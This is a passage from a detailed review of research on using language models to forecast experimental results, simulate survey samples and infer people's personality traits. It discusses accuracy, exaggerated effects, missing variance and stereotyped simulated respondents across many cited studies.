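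This is a problem for some of the other evidence. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 experiments about real-world behaviour, all taken from well-known economics papers, which are the ones a model is most likely to have read about.

### Effects twice as large as the real ones

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the sizes of the 469 effects, by a factor of about two according to Bickley. This error doesn't affect the correlation.

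The error can lead researchers to recruit too few people for an experiment. Suppose GPT-4 forecasts an effect of 0.2 standard deviations and the true effect is 0.1. With the usual statistical test, a researcher needs about 390 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about 1,570 for an effect of 0.1. A researcher who believed the forecast and recruited 390 per group would have less than a 30% chance of detecting the real effect, and might drop a message that works.

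Halving the forecasts would fix the average error if they also overestimated effects by a factor of two in new experiments. *Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts for 100 research projects, finds that human forecasters also overestimate treatment effects on average, although their average forecast predicts the actual effect quite well.

Other failures are harder to correct. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 in place of the participants. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions. In an interaction, one effect depends on something else, for example when a message persuades young people but annoys older ones. A forecaster can often predict a main effect from the gist of the message, but predicting an interaction requires knowing how the reaction differs between people or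 situations.

Chen and colleagues found that experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were especially hard to predict. Bickley adds that GPT-4 predicted broadly well across demographic groups in the *Nature* study, though it was somewhat more accurate for white and Republican samples.

The least encouraging results come from a climate experiment with 59,508 participants in 62 countries. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) had three language models simulate each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and performance on a task that measured environmental action, all on scales from 0 to 100. They compared the models with two ordinary regressions fitted to people's real answers. The language models' average error for individual answers was only 1.07 times that of the regressions. Their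 average error for the effects of the 11 interventions was 2.1 times that of the regressions, about 9 points compared with 4.

Li and Ji then tried to improve the simulation by choosing the prompt that best reproduced the answers of people who had received no intervention, as a researcher without experimental results would have to. That prompt, which included real answers from similar people, made the simulated answers more accurate but most of the forecast effects less accurate. For one model, Claude 3 Haiku, the error in the forecast effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A prompt that told the models to reason through a theory of environmental values improved most of the forecast effects, but the researchers would not have reliably chosen it by looking at individual answers.

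These results are much worse than those of Ashokkumar and colleagues, possibly for several reasons. The regressions used real data from the experiment. Li and Ji used small, cheap models (the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite) and measured the size of the errors instead of a correlation. They also covered many countries and a task that required effort, and the errors were largest for action, whereas all 70 main experiments in the *Nature* study were American surveys.

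Stanford's *Experimental Results Forecaster*, the public demonstration that accompanies Ashokkumar and colleagues' research, runs on GPT-4o-mini to save money, so its forecasts may not be as good as those GPT-4 made for the paper.

### Do newer models predict better?

GPT-4 predicted the results of the experiment that Lippert and colleagues studied far better than GPT-3.5, whose forecasts correlated with the results at only 0.07. But this is only one experiment, and both models are now old.

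Vivalt's study has the best evidence on recent models. She had the models forecast effects directly instead of simulating respondents, and measured effects in standard deviations so that outcomes such as income and school attendance could be compared. Her main sample has 1,459 effects from 36 papers. The table covers the 862 effects from 21 papers that appeared from May 2026 onwards, after all six models' training cutoffs. Mean squared error is the average of the squared forecast errors, so large errors count heavily.

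| Forecast | Mean squared error | Reduction compared with always forecasting zero |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.0400 | |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 | 41% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 | 47% |

The newest OpenAI model did best, but most of the improvement came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5. Part of that improvement may come from the settings, because Vivalt had to run GPT-5.1 with less reasoning effort and a lower output limit. The other five models performed similarly, and Fable 5 did slightly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Vivalt concludes that more capable models tend to forecast better, but notes that the differences are not always statistically significant. With only 21 papers, a few badly predicted ones can change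 the ranking.

Some of the remaining error comes from sampling error in the experiments. A study with a few hundred participants measures its effect imprecisely, so even someone who knew the true effect would not predict the published number exactly. Vivalt subtracted this sampling error for the 538 effects where she could calculate it. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was then 0.0145, which is 62% lower than the 0.0383 from always forecasting zero.

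The newer models also exaggerated much less than GPT-4 did. Vivalt fitted lines relating the actual effects to the forecasts, so forecasts twice as large as the actual effects would give a slope of 0.5. The slope was 0.86 for Opus 4.8 and GPT-6 Astra and 0.90 for Fable 5. Newer models may be better at estimating how small most effects are, but asking for the effect directly could also reduce exaggeration, or economics experiments could be easier to predict. These two studies don't show which explanation is right, because Vivalt did not test GPT-4 and Ashokkumar and colleagues used a different method on different experiments.

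The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that would contain the result 80% of the time, and about 80% of them did. Forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors, so a researcher can use the width to decide which forecasts to distrust.

### Forecasting and understanding

Bickley accepts that GPT-4's forecasts are impressive but argues that a system that predicts people's responses doesn't necessarily understand their behaviour. He cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which AI output seems so insightful that researchers overestimate how much they have learned. A correct forecast that one message will work better than another doesn't explain why, and the model's own explanation may be plausible but wrong.

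His main example is that the forecasts overestimate effects. This is a good reason to be careful with them, but a weak argument that the model doesn't understand people, since human forecasters overestimate effects too and nobody concludes the same about them.

Li and Ji have better evidence for his view. They edited some of the climate messages and checked whether the forecasts changed sensibly. When they reversed the persuasive force of a message about the scientific consensus, the predicted effect fell by 4.5 points for belief and 3.7 for policy support, as expected. But the predicted effect on action rose by 3.5 points when they removed the persuasive force and fell by 1.3 when they reversed it. If the forecasts reflected how the message leads people to act, removing its persuasive force should not have raised the predicted effect.

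The models seem to have inferred actions partly from attitudes. Among the real participants, environmental action correlated with belief in climate change at only 0.11. In the simulated answers, the correlation was 0.39, or 0.75 with the prompt about environmental values. People who write about the climate may well write more about believers who act on their beliefs than about those who don't. But Li and Ji used small models, and a larger one might pass the same test.

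Bickley also points out that companies can change or retire their models without notice, which makes the research hard to repeat. This has already happened to GPT-4. Ashokkumar and colleagues are less affected because they also got high correlations from prominent open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep.

### What the forecasts are for

Ashokkumar and colleagues present language models as a way to supplement experiments. They surveyed 460 social scientists about likely uses and risks, and tested three of these uses on their archives: pilot testing, choosing which interventions to study, and identifying published effects that need replication.

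GPT-4 is well suited to choosing interventions, because the choice depends on the order of the forecasts, not their size. Suppose a health agency has ten draft messages and can afford to test one. If the forecasts and true effects follow a normal distribution and correlate at r, the message with the highest forecast will on average beat the typical message by 1.54 × r standard deviations of the true effects. That is 1.3 standard deviations for a correlation of 0.85 and 0.6 for 0.4. So even a mediocre forecast is worth having when it costs almost nothing, provided the agency still tests the message on people.

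Using simulations as evidence in their own right is more contentious. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) write in *This human study did not involve human subjects* that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behaviour. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) tests whether researchers would reach the same conclusions with a model in place of their participants. Some models reproduced the direction of the human effects and the interactions, while others exaggerated or distorted them. Without human data, a researcher can't easily tell which kind of model they are using.

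Vivalt asks what economists gain from studies that only modestly change what people already expected, if a model can forecast the results this well from the plans alone. She suggests more ambitious projects. Her question is fair, although a small surprise can still matter when a government is about to spend a lot of money on a programme.

The same ability to pick effective messages can do harm. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated against COVID. Bickley notes that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccine messages may still help someone choose the most damaging existing ones, and he wants safeguards against such ranking. These safeguards will be difficult to design, because a health agency deciding which rumours to rebut first would ask the model for the same ranking.

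## Simulated respondents: whether a model can stand in for a whole sample

Besides asking a language model to forecast an item's mean, researchers can have it fill in the whole questionnaire hundreds of times, each time as a different invented person, and analyse the answers as if they came from a survey. Ashokkumar and colleagues used imaginary Americans of this kind, but they only needed the difference between two averages. A psychologist trying out a new questionnaire on a simulated sample also needs the answers to vary as much as people's do and the items to correlate as they do in people's answers. Otherwise any alpha or factor analysis will be wrong.

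Early results were encouraging. In *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* (2024), de Winter, Driessen and Dodou had GPT-4 invent 2,000 people and complete three questionnaires as each of them, including a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory (BFI). The item means correlated strongly with published averages, and the answers formed five clear components. Older characters scored lower on sensation seeking, as expected. However, some other correlations differed from those in the literature. The correlations between traits also depended partly on the kind of characters the researchers requested, and changed when they tried four new sets of 2,000 people, including a "realistic" set and a cinematic one.

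### 111 Italian students and 300 simulated ones

*Large language models as psychometric laboratories?* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) compared simulated answers with real ones. It used a ten-item Italian questionnaire, with two items for each Big Five trait, that GPT-4 had written for an earlier study. In that study, 111 Italian university students, 87 of them women, answered GPT-4's questionnaires and an established ten-item test. Correlations with the established test ranged from 0.25 to 0.74, so GPT-4's items seem to measure some traits much better than others.

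Carpi and De Vincenzo then had gpt-4-turbo, a later version of GPT-4, produce two samples of 150 respondents. For the first, they gave it the same instruction every time, to answer as an Italian university student. For the second, they described a particular student by age, sex or gender, field of study, housing and job, picking each detail at random from a list of plausible ones.

| | Real students | Same instruction every time | Individual descriptions |
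|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers to an item | standard deviation usually above 1.2 | very small for several items | larger, but still below the students' |
| Trait means compared with the students' | | higher agreeableness, extraversion and openness, lower conscientiousness | same pattern |
| Correlations between traits | neuroticism negatively related to extraversion and openness | mostly near zero, but too high between conscientiousness and agreeableness | some with the wrong sign |
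| Similarity to the students' correlations | | 0.37 | 0.08 |

The simulated students were mostly too nice. Language models often describe themselves flatteringly too. In a study described in Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. Carpi and De Vincenzo's simulated students, however, were less conscientious than the real ones, perhaps because so much writing about students is about missed deadlines.

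The similarity scores in the last row of the table are imprecise because five traits form only ten pairs. Each score is the correlation between the ten human correlations and the ten simulated ones. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.34 to 0.81 for the first sample and from −0.58 to 0.68 for the second, so the study doesn't establish that individual descriptions made the correlations worse. The evidence for the loss of spread is stronger, since it affected many items and both samples.

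Carpi and De Vincenzo conclude that language models may be useful for writing items and for exploratory tests, but that researchers shouldn't use them in place of people to validate a questionnaire. They acknowledge that they tested one family of models, a very short questionnaire and a convenience sample. Still, GPT-4 did not answer the items the way people do, even though it had written them itself.

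### How the averages can be right and the rest wrong

People who fit the same description still differ. Among 1,000 women aged 22 who study biology and live with their parents, some love parties and others dread them. If a model gives each simulated woman the most typical answer, its 1,000 answers will have roughly the right mean but almost no spread.

Suppose the descriptions account for 5% of the variance in people's answers to an item. A model that gave each simulated person the true average for people of that description would get the overall mean right, but the standard deviation of its answers would be only √0.05, or about 22%, of the human one.

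Researchers can try to restore the spread by raising the temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely words more often. Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023), in *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, used the highest temperature available and had GPT-4 answer a ten-item Big Five questionnaire 1,000 times as an American adult. On a scale from 2 to 14, its extraversion scores had a standard deviation of 0.99, compared with 2.90 for real Americans.

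Even if the random variation were large enough, it could destroy the correlations. Suppose two items correlate at 0.5 among people, and the model fills in the missing 95% of the variance at random, separately for each answer. The answers would then vary as much as people's do, but the correlation couldn't exceed 0.05, because the random parts are unrelated. Six such items would have an alpha of at most 0.24 instead of 0.86. This probably happened in Carpi and De Vincenzo's first sample, where the instruction never changed and all the variation came from chance. They give a similar explanation, that a model has no lasting personal history linking one answer to the next.

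The opposite error, in which the items correlate far too strongly, is also possible. If a description contains the word "shy", a model may give the shy answer to every item about social life, whereas a real shy person might love karaoke. A model that fills in the whole questionnaire in one reply can also base later answers on its earlier ones.

Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues provide an example of both errors in *The Personality Trap* (2026). They started with answers GPT-4o gave as 826 invented students to a short Eysenck questionnaire with 24 yes-or-no questions and four scales from 0 to 6. As a control, they drew every answer independently but kept the proportion of "yes" answers to each question.

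| Extraversion scale | Mean | Standard deviation | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's simulated students | 2.26 | 2.79 | 0.98 |
| Independent random answers | 2.23 | 1.20 | 0.03 |

GPT-4o's simulated students and the random answers have almost the same mean, but neither sample looks human. With a mean of 2.26, the largest possible standard deviation is 2.91, reached only if everybody scores 0 or 6. GPT-4o's students came close to that, so nearly all of them were either complete introverts or complete extraverts. The random answers have the opposite problem, with no consistency at all. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, by Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), who ran the original simulation, reports a standard deviation of 1.83 for real Spanish students.

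A model may contain better information about correlations between items than its simulated responses show. When Schoenegger and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly to estimate the correlations between pairs of items, its estimates correlated 0.78 with the real values. In a simulation, the model generates each respondent without access to the others, so it can't check whether the whole sample has the right correlations. For a psychologist who wants to know which items belong together, asking directly is probably better and cheaper.

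### 310 agents and 1,710 adjectives

The HEXACO model, with its extra trait of honesty-humility, rests partly on a 2004 study in which 310 people rated themselves on 1,710 adjectives. In *Applying psychometrics to large language model simulated populations*, Mercer, Martin and Swatton (2026) repeated the study with 310 GPT-4 agents. GPT-4 wrote a short biography for each agent, with a name, age, occupation, hobbies and some facts about its personality. The researchers matched the occupations to the census for England and Wales, then had each agent rate every adjective on a nine-point scale.

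All 310 agents gave the same rating for "adulterous", "flammable", "homicidal", "illiterate", "lewd", "murderous" and "sadistic". Hardly anybody would describe themselves as homicidal, but complete agreement about "lewd" seems unlikely among 310 real people. Mercer and colleagues suspect that safety training taught the model to avoid such words. In a less varied population, with 83 occupations instead of 272, the number of adjectives that every agent rated the same rose to 44, including "dishonest", "violent" and "elfish".

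Where the agents differed, they were often too consistent. In the six-factor solution, the highest loading was 0.91, compared with 0.66 in the human study. If the factors are uncorrelated, an adjective with a loading of 0.91 shares 83% of its variance with its factor, compared with 44% for a loading of 0.66. Mercer and colleagues let their factors correlate, unlike the original study, which may explain a little of the gap. The six factors accounted for about the same share of the total variance in both studies (19.7% for the agents and 20.2% for people), so the agents were extremely consistent about some adjectives and much less so about others.

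Mercer and colleagues found that ten factors fitted the agents better than six. They preferred the ten-factor solution because it had the highest average alpha, 0.73. In the six-factor solution, three alphas were above 0.9 and the other three were negative. With ten factors, HEXACO's emotionality split into three, one of which was mostly about gender, with "womanly" and "feminine" at one end and "gentlemanlike" and "masculine" at the other.

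Those negative values are suspicious because forgetting to reverse some of the items produces such values. The factors with the highest alphas consist almost entirely of adjectives that load in the same direction, whereas some with low alphas mix opposites such as "overneat" and "messy". If the calculation left out the reversal, ten factors may have looked best because of that error. The excessive loadings and the identical ratings don't depend on whether the items were reversed.

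The agents' personality structure also depended on small details of the biographies. GPT-4 was supposed to give each character two good qualities and one bad one. In the less varied population, the bad qualities were mild, such as poor time management, and no honesty factor appeared. After the researchers corrected this for the census-based population, dishonesty became the first of the ten factors, with loadings above 0.9 for "sly", "sneaky" and "deceptive". A psychologist who saw only one population could have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether honesty is a basic dimension of personality.

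Mercer and colleagues also checked 342 pairs of opposites, such as "kind" and "unkind". On a consistency scale from 0 to 1, 83% of the pairs scored at least 0.75. Among the failures, many male agents rejected both "ladylike" and "unladylike", apparently because neither seemed to apply to men. Other agents accepted both "impressionable" and "unimpressionable", taking the first to mean open to new ideas and the second to mean steadfast. People also prefer flattering descriptions, but they would probably notice the contradiction.

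Agents with longer biographies were generally more consistent. *Generative Personality Simulation via Theory-Informed Structured Interview* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposes structured interviews based on psychological theory, because models' answers are often less diverse than people's. More detail should help if the details vary as they do among people. But Mercer and colleagues observed that GPT-4 tends to assign personality traits by stereotype, making software engineers introverted, for example. Longer biographies based on such stereotypes would make each agent more consistent without making the sample more realistic.

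### The people that models invent

Amidei and colleagues studied what kinds of people models produce when they are free to choose. They gave five models the 826 sets of answers to the Eysenck questionnaire and asked for a description of the person behind each set. They did this ten times with each model. These are the average percentages:

| Model | Women | Non-binary | White | Agnostic | Conservative |
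|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 29 | 99 | 85 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91 | 0 | 89 | 91 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88 | 3 | 62 | 100 | 1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0 | 0 | 100 | 23 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22 | 0 | 99 | 37 | 43 |

The invented people were on average about 30 years old, and most lived in large American cities. None were Muslim or Jewish. Every model worked from the same answers, so the large differences between the rows come from the models.

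A model that favors typical answers can produce results like these. If 55% of the people with a certain set of answers are women, a model that always chooses the more likely option will make all of them women. Llama 3.2 made all 826 people men, ten times in a row, although 79% of the students whom GPT-4o had originally impersonated were women.

Amidei and colleagues also changed the answers to give everyone the highest possible score for psychoticism, Eysenck's name for impulsiveness and difficulty accepting rules. The proportion of non-binary characters rose from 29% to 89% for GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% for Claude, while Llama 3.1 made 94% of its characters men. Amidei and colleagues know of no research that links psychoticism to being non-binary or LGBTQ+, and they worry that the models associate minorities with a trait that includes aggression and antisocial behaviour. A researcher who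 used such a sample to study attitudes to the police, for example, could mistake this stereotype for a finding.

The original answers came from GPT-4o, so the study can't show how well models would guess real people's demographics from their answers. Researchers can avoid part of the problem by setting the demographics themselves, as Mercer and colleagues did with occupations. But they let GPT-4 choose the agents' genders, and ended up with 200 men and 102 women.

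### Errors at the ends of the scale

In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could answer a 60-item version of the BFI as 125 Facebook users would, based on the users' posts. Most such studies report only an average error, but Di Cursi and colleagues also calculated the error separately for the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of people on each trait.

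GPT-4's average error for openness was 0.50 on a five-point scale, but the error was about 1.1 for the least open people, 0.4 for the middle group and 0.2 for the most open. GPT-4 seems to have described nearly everybody as fairly open, which keeps the average error low in a sample with a median of 4.25 but misses the much less open people.

The users' posts contributed little to this result. Without any posts, GPT-4's error was 0.58, and two much smaller models, Gemma and Llama 3.1, had an error of 0.47. Di Cursi and colleagues mainly compare the models with scores drawn at random from a large earlier survey, which had an error of 0.68. That baseline is easy to beat. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, always guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.80σ, while drawing random scores from the correct distribution gives 1.13σ. The users' openness scores had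 a standard deviation of 0.62, so giving all 125 people the group's mean would produce an error of about 0.49, and GPT-4 did no better than that after reading their posts.

This calculation also shows that predicting individuals accurately can conflict with producing a realistic sample. The random scores have the right spread, but they are poor guesses about each person, and less accurate than giving everyone the average, which produces a sample with no spread. A model can't do well at both unless it has a lot of information about each person, so a low average error is weak evidence that its answers could replace a survey.

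Di Cursi and colleagues also gave the models each person's actual Big Five scores instead of their posts. GPT-4 then answered well for people with low, middling and high scores in extraversion and neuroticism, and somewhat less reliably for the other traits. The three smaller models still tended to do badly at one end of the scale or the other. GPT-4 can therefore imitate a person with an unusual personality fairly well if it is given that person's trait scores.

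A researcher could repair a simulated sample by drawing trait scores from published means, standard deviations and correlations, then putting those scores in the instructions. Mercer and colleagues report that Huang and colleagues tried this and got results very similar to those based on real people's profiles. But the spread and the correlations between traits would come from the published statistics, so finding them again in the simulated answers would prove very little. The method also requires earlier data, which a researcher developing a questionnaire for a new trait doesn't have.

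### Other languages and cultures

Monsa expects forecasts like GPT-4's to be weaker outside English-speaking and Western settings, but she told The Jerusalem Post that results for Hebrew-speaking Israelis should be close. Ferreira and colleagues had GPT-4o answer the Eysenck questionnaire as the same 826 students in Hebrew, Spanish, English, Slovak, Portuguese and Turkish. Only the Spanish results have a human comparison. The table gives means, with standard deviations in brackets. The Spanish scoring of the lie scale is reversed to match the Hebrew, so a high score means claiming to be unusually virtuous.

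| Scale (0 to 6) | Real Spanish students | GPT-4o in Spanish | GPT-4o in Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 4.56 (1.83) | 2.21 (2.67) | 2.76 (2.55) |
| Neuroticism | 2.52 (1.85) | 3.28 (2.33) | 2.65 (2.12) |
| Psychoticism | 1.71 (1.20) | 1.04 (1.05) | 0.39 (0.77) |
| Lie | 2.71 (1.61) | 5.39 (0.60) | 5.90 (0.31) |

Even the averages are wrong in the simulated samples. The real students were mostly extraverted, while the simulated ones were mostly introverted. The lie scale includes questions such as whether people have ever taken anything that belonged to someone else, "even a pin or button". Real students admit to some of these things, but GPT-4o's simulated students claimed almost perfect virtue in all six languages. A forecaster who predicted answers only from their social desirability would make the same mistake.

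GPT-4o also exaggerated differences between groups. In Spanish, the simulated arts and design students averaged 5.86 out of 6 for neuroticism, and the science and engineering students averaged 2.03. Real arts students also tend to score higher, but the simulated ones had a standard deviation of only 0.41, so almost all of them scored at or near the maximum.

The Hebrew results are weak evidence for or against Monsa's expectation, because the simulated people were students at Spanish universities whatever the language of the questionnaire, and Ferreira and colleagues had no answers from Israelis for comparison. They do show that language alone can change a simulated sample. The same characters averaged 0.39 for psychoticism in Hebrew and 2.11 in Slovak, a gap larger than the standard deviation among real Spanish students. Differences between the translations may account for part of the gap.

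Niszczota and colleagues separated language from nationality by having GPT-4 play both Americans and South Koreans in both languages. These are the average scores for conscientiousness, on the scale from 2 to 14:

| | English questionnaire | Korean questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated Americans | 12.57 | 11.71 |
| Simulated South Koreans | 12.43 | 11.57 |

In the human studies, Americans answering in English averaged 10.80 and Koreans answering in Korean averaged 9.42. GPT-4 reproduced the direction of this difference, as it did for all five traits. Changing the simulated person from American to Korean lowered the score by only 0.14, while changing the questionnaire from English to Korean lowered it by 0.86. The Korean wording may be harder to agree with, or a Korean questionnaire may lead GPT-4 to draw on text by Koreans even when the instructions ask for an American.

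The simulated scores varied little, which makes such comparisons harder to interpret. For openness, the real gap between Americans and Koreans was 2.30 points and the simulated gap was 0.72, less than a third as large. Psychologists usually measure such gaps in standard deviations, and in those units the real gap was 0.99 and the simulated one 0.59. The simulated gap looks closer to the real one here because it is divided by a smaller standard deviation.

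GPT-4's trait means were off by an average of 1.25 points for Americans answering in English and 1.85 for Koreans answering in Korean, consistent with Monsa's general expectation. Her more specific prediction about Israelis assumes that a Western culture matters more than the language of the questionnaire, but the conscientiousness scores give reason to doubt that. Her lab could test the assumption by giving the same items to Israelis fluent in Hebrew and English, with half the participants answering in each language, and comparing each group's answers with forecasts from GPT-4o or a newer model.

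## Predicting one person's answers

To predict how one person's answers will differ from the group's average, a model needs information about that person, such as a recording of them talking or their answers to other questions. Its predictions then have to be more accurate than guessing the group's average answer for everyone.

### Better than guessing the average

Predicting the average for everyone is hard to improve on when people answer alike. Suppose 70 people in 100 mark 4 for "is generally trusting", 15 mark 3 and 15 mark 5. A forecaster who predicts 4 for everyone is exactly right for 70 and off by 0.3 points on average. A model with 70% accuracy on this item may therefore be unable to tell one person from another.

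A better check is to correlate the predictions with the real answers across people, which gives no credit for predicting the same answer for everyone. These correlations are easy to overrate, though. The table assumes normally distributed scores and predictions with the best possible level and spread.

| Correlation across people | Reduction in the typical miss, compared with guessing the average | Chance of putting two random people in the right order |
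|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2% | 56% |
| 0.36 | 7% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 29% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 56% | 86% |

### Reading personality from what people say

Early attempts to infer personality from ordinary text had modest results. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 estimated users' Big Five traits from their Facebook posts. The average correlation between these estimates and the users' questionnaire scores was 0.29.

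*Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text* (Wright, Ringwald and colleagues, 2026) used speech from more than 160 people, some of whom recorded short daily video diaries while others said aloud whatever came to mind. Seven commercial language models read each person's transcripts and answered personality questions as that person would. "Zero-shot" means that the models were given no scored transcripts from other people as examples.

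*Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, a later study with the same scoring approach, used short video diaries. Participants had a minute to describe the most significant event of their day, including how they behaved and felt, and the average video contained 120 words.

Wright and colleagues found that the models' scores agreed with self-reports as well as, or better than, established benchmarks such as ratings by other people. Neither their abstract nor the university's announcement gives the correlation. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) describes the agreement as moderate, its term for correlations between 0.3 and 0.5. The average of all seven models' scores agreed best with self-reports, probably because averaging partly cancels out the models'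 mistakes, as it does people's.

It is less clear whether the models predict a person's answers better than the person's friends do. The University of Michigan's announcement, *Say what’s on your mind*, states that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than ratings from friends or family did, but also that the study did not test how AI compares with friends or family. Both statements can be true if the researchers compared their correlations with published ones from other studies, as the abstract's mention of benchmarks suggests.

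Whether a model predicts a person's self-ratings as well as other people do depends on the benchmark. Wang and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which self-ratings and other people's ratings of the Big Five correlated at 0.36 on average. John and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.55 between self-ratings on the Big Five Inventory (BFI) and ratings by three peers. A model that scored 0.45 would exceed the first figure but fall well short of the second.

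Wang and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison between language models and human judges. While the team was developing a personality interview, doctoral students read the transcripts and rated the speakers, and these ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.36. For the finished version, 357 people spent about 34 minutes answering 32 open questions. Seven language models then filled in a 60-item Big Five questionnaire as each person, and their average correlations with self-ratings were between 0.43 and 0.52. However, the students and the models rated different people, and *Mind Reading or Misreading?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which human raters and partners consistently outperformed GPT-4.

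Judging accuracy against self-reports also favours a model that works from people's own words. Suppose Ben considers himself patient and his friends disagree. His diary describes how calmly he waited in a queue, so the model rates him as patient, which matches his own rating. His friends' ratings will match his less closely, even if they are right.

According to the University of Michigan, the models' scores also predicted people's emotions, stress and social behaviour, and whether they had received a mental health diagnosis or sought treatment. These links are better evidence that the scores mean something than agreement with a personality questionnaire, although a person who describes a panic attack in a diary has stated their anxiety almost directly.

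### A less successful test with 518 interviews

Zhu and colleagues found that a model given only instructions and an interview transcript could predict almost nothing about a person's answers. They used interviews with 518 people from five earlier studies of how people adjust to stress. These included firefighters, people with multiple sclerosis, injured people and first-year students. Participants spoke for up to three minutes on each of three to five prompts, and the average interview contained 2,955 words.

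The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to estimate each person's five trait scores from their transcript. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, training it further on 80% of the transcripts and the speakers' real scores. They did this twice and tested the results on the remaining 20%. The table shows how the models' estimates correlated with self-reports.

| Trait | GPT-5 mini, instructions only | GPT-4.1 mini, fine-tuned (two runs) |
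|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.16 | 0.69 and 0.72 |
| Agreeableness | 0.07 | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Neuroticism | −0.03 | 0.42 and 0.40 |
| Extraversion | −0.09 | 0.39 and 0.17 |
| Openness | −0.03 | −0.09 and −0.14 |

GPT-5 mini's estimates of conscientiousness and agreeableness were off by more than 1.4 points on a five-point scale. If the real scores follow a normal distribution, guessing the group's mean for everyone would have produced errors of only about 1.0 and 0.9. Instructions to reason step by step hardly changed the correlations.

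Zhu and colleagues suggest that Wright and colleagues had better results partly because their participants spoke more freely. That may be part of the reason, but Wang and colleagues also used interviews with set questions, and their models did much better than GPT-5 mini. The questions Wang and colleagues used were about personality, while a firefighter describing a frightening call may say more about the fire than about themselves. GPT-5 mini also had to name five scores directly, whereas the models in the other two studies answered the questionnaire items.

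The self-reports were also imprecise, because the questionnaire had only ten items. Its reliability (Cronbach's alpha) ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Even a perfect measure of the underlying trait would correlate with these scores at only about 0.66 (√0.43) for openness and 0.83 (√0.69) for conscientiousness. This imprecision lowers every figure in the table, but it can't explain correlations near zero.

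Fine-tuning helped, and *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* similarly reports the worst results for zero-shot models. But some of the improvement in Zhu and colleagues' study may come from pooling five groups of people. The prompts differed between the groups, so a fine-tuned model could learn to identify a firefighter, for example, and predict the firefighters' average. GPT-5 mini was given no scores, so it had no information about how the groups' averages differed.

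Differences between the groups would have to account for about half of the variance in conscientiousness to produce a correlation of 0.7 this way. That would be a lot for ordinary personality differences. However, the participants' average scores for conscientiousness and agreeableness were below the midpoint of the scale, which is odd because people usually describe themselves flatteringly. If the five studies recorded or scored the answers differently, the groups' scores could differ a great deal even if their personalities were similar.

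The results from a simpler program would also fit this explanation. Its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.31 on average when Zhu and colleagues trained it on 82 people, and at 0.27 when they trained it on 414. A program that only had to recognise five groups would not need many examples. Zhu and colleagues think training on more people may not have helped because they never adjusted the program's settings. Calculating the correlations separately within each group would show how much the fine-tuned model had learned about individuals.

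### Twenty answers and nine other questionnaires

A model can also base its predictions on a person's answers to a short questionnaire. *From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) used data from 816 people in China who had answered 20 Big Five items and nine other questionnaires on subjects such as stress, anxiety, coping and resilience. The study gave language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, only each person's 20 Big Five answers and had them fill in the other nine questionnaires as that person.

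To score the models, Liu and colleagues calculated how strongly each Big Five trait correlated with each of the other scales, once in the predicted answers and once in the real ones. They compared the two sets of correlations. For Gemini, a straight-line fit between the two sets explained 92% of the variance (R² = 0.92).

This shows that Gemini could predict fairly well which traits go with which problems, the kind of ability GPT-4 needed to forecast correlations between items. Because it doesn't show how well Gemini predicted Carla's own answers, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that language models can "precisely predict individual participants' psychological traits" goes well beyond their main result.

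They object that scoring individual predictions would be misleading, because the Big Five are only partly related to the other scales. This does limit how accurate the predictions can be, but the limit applies equally to anyone who wants to know how anxious Carla is. If the best possible prediction from her 20 answers correlates with anxiety at 0.6 across people, no model can do better from those answers alone.

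Gemini's correlations were also too strong, by about 42%. Liu and colleagues call this "structural amplification" and explain that a model answers like an idealised participant, without the noise people add when they get distracted or misread items. In support, they report a higher average alpha for the models' answers (0.87) than for people's (0.75). The correlations in people's answers also became stronger when they kept only the 309 people who had not rushed.

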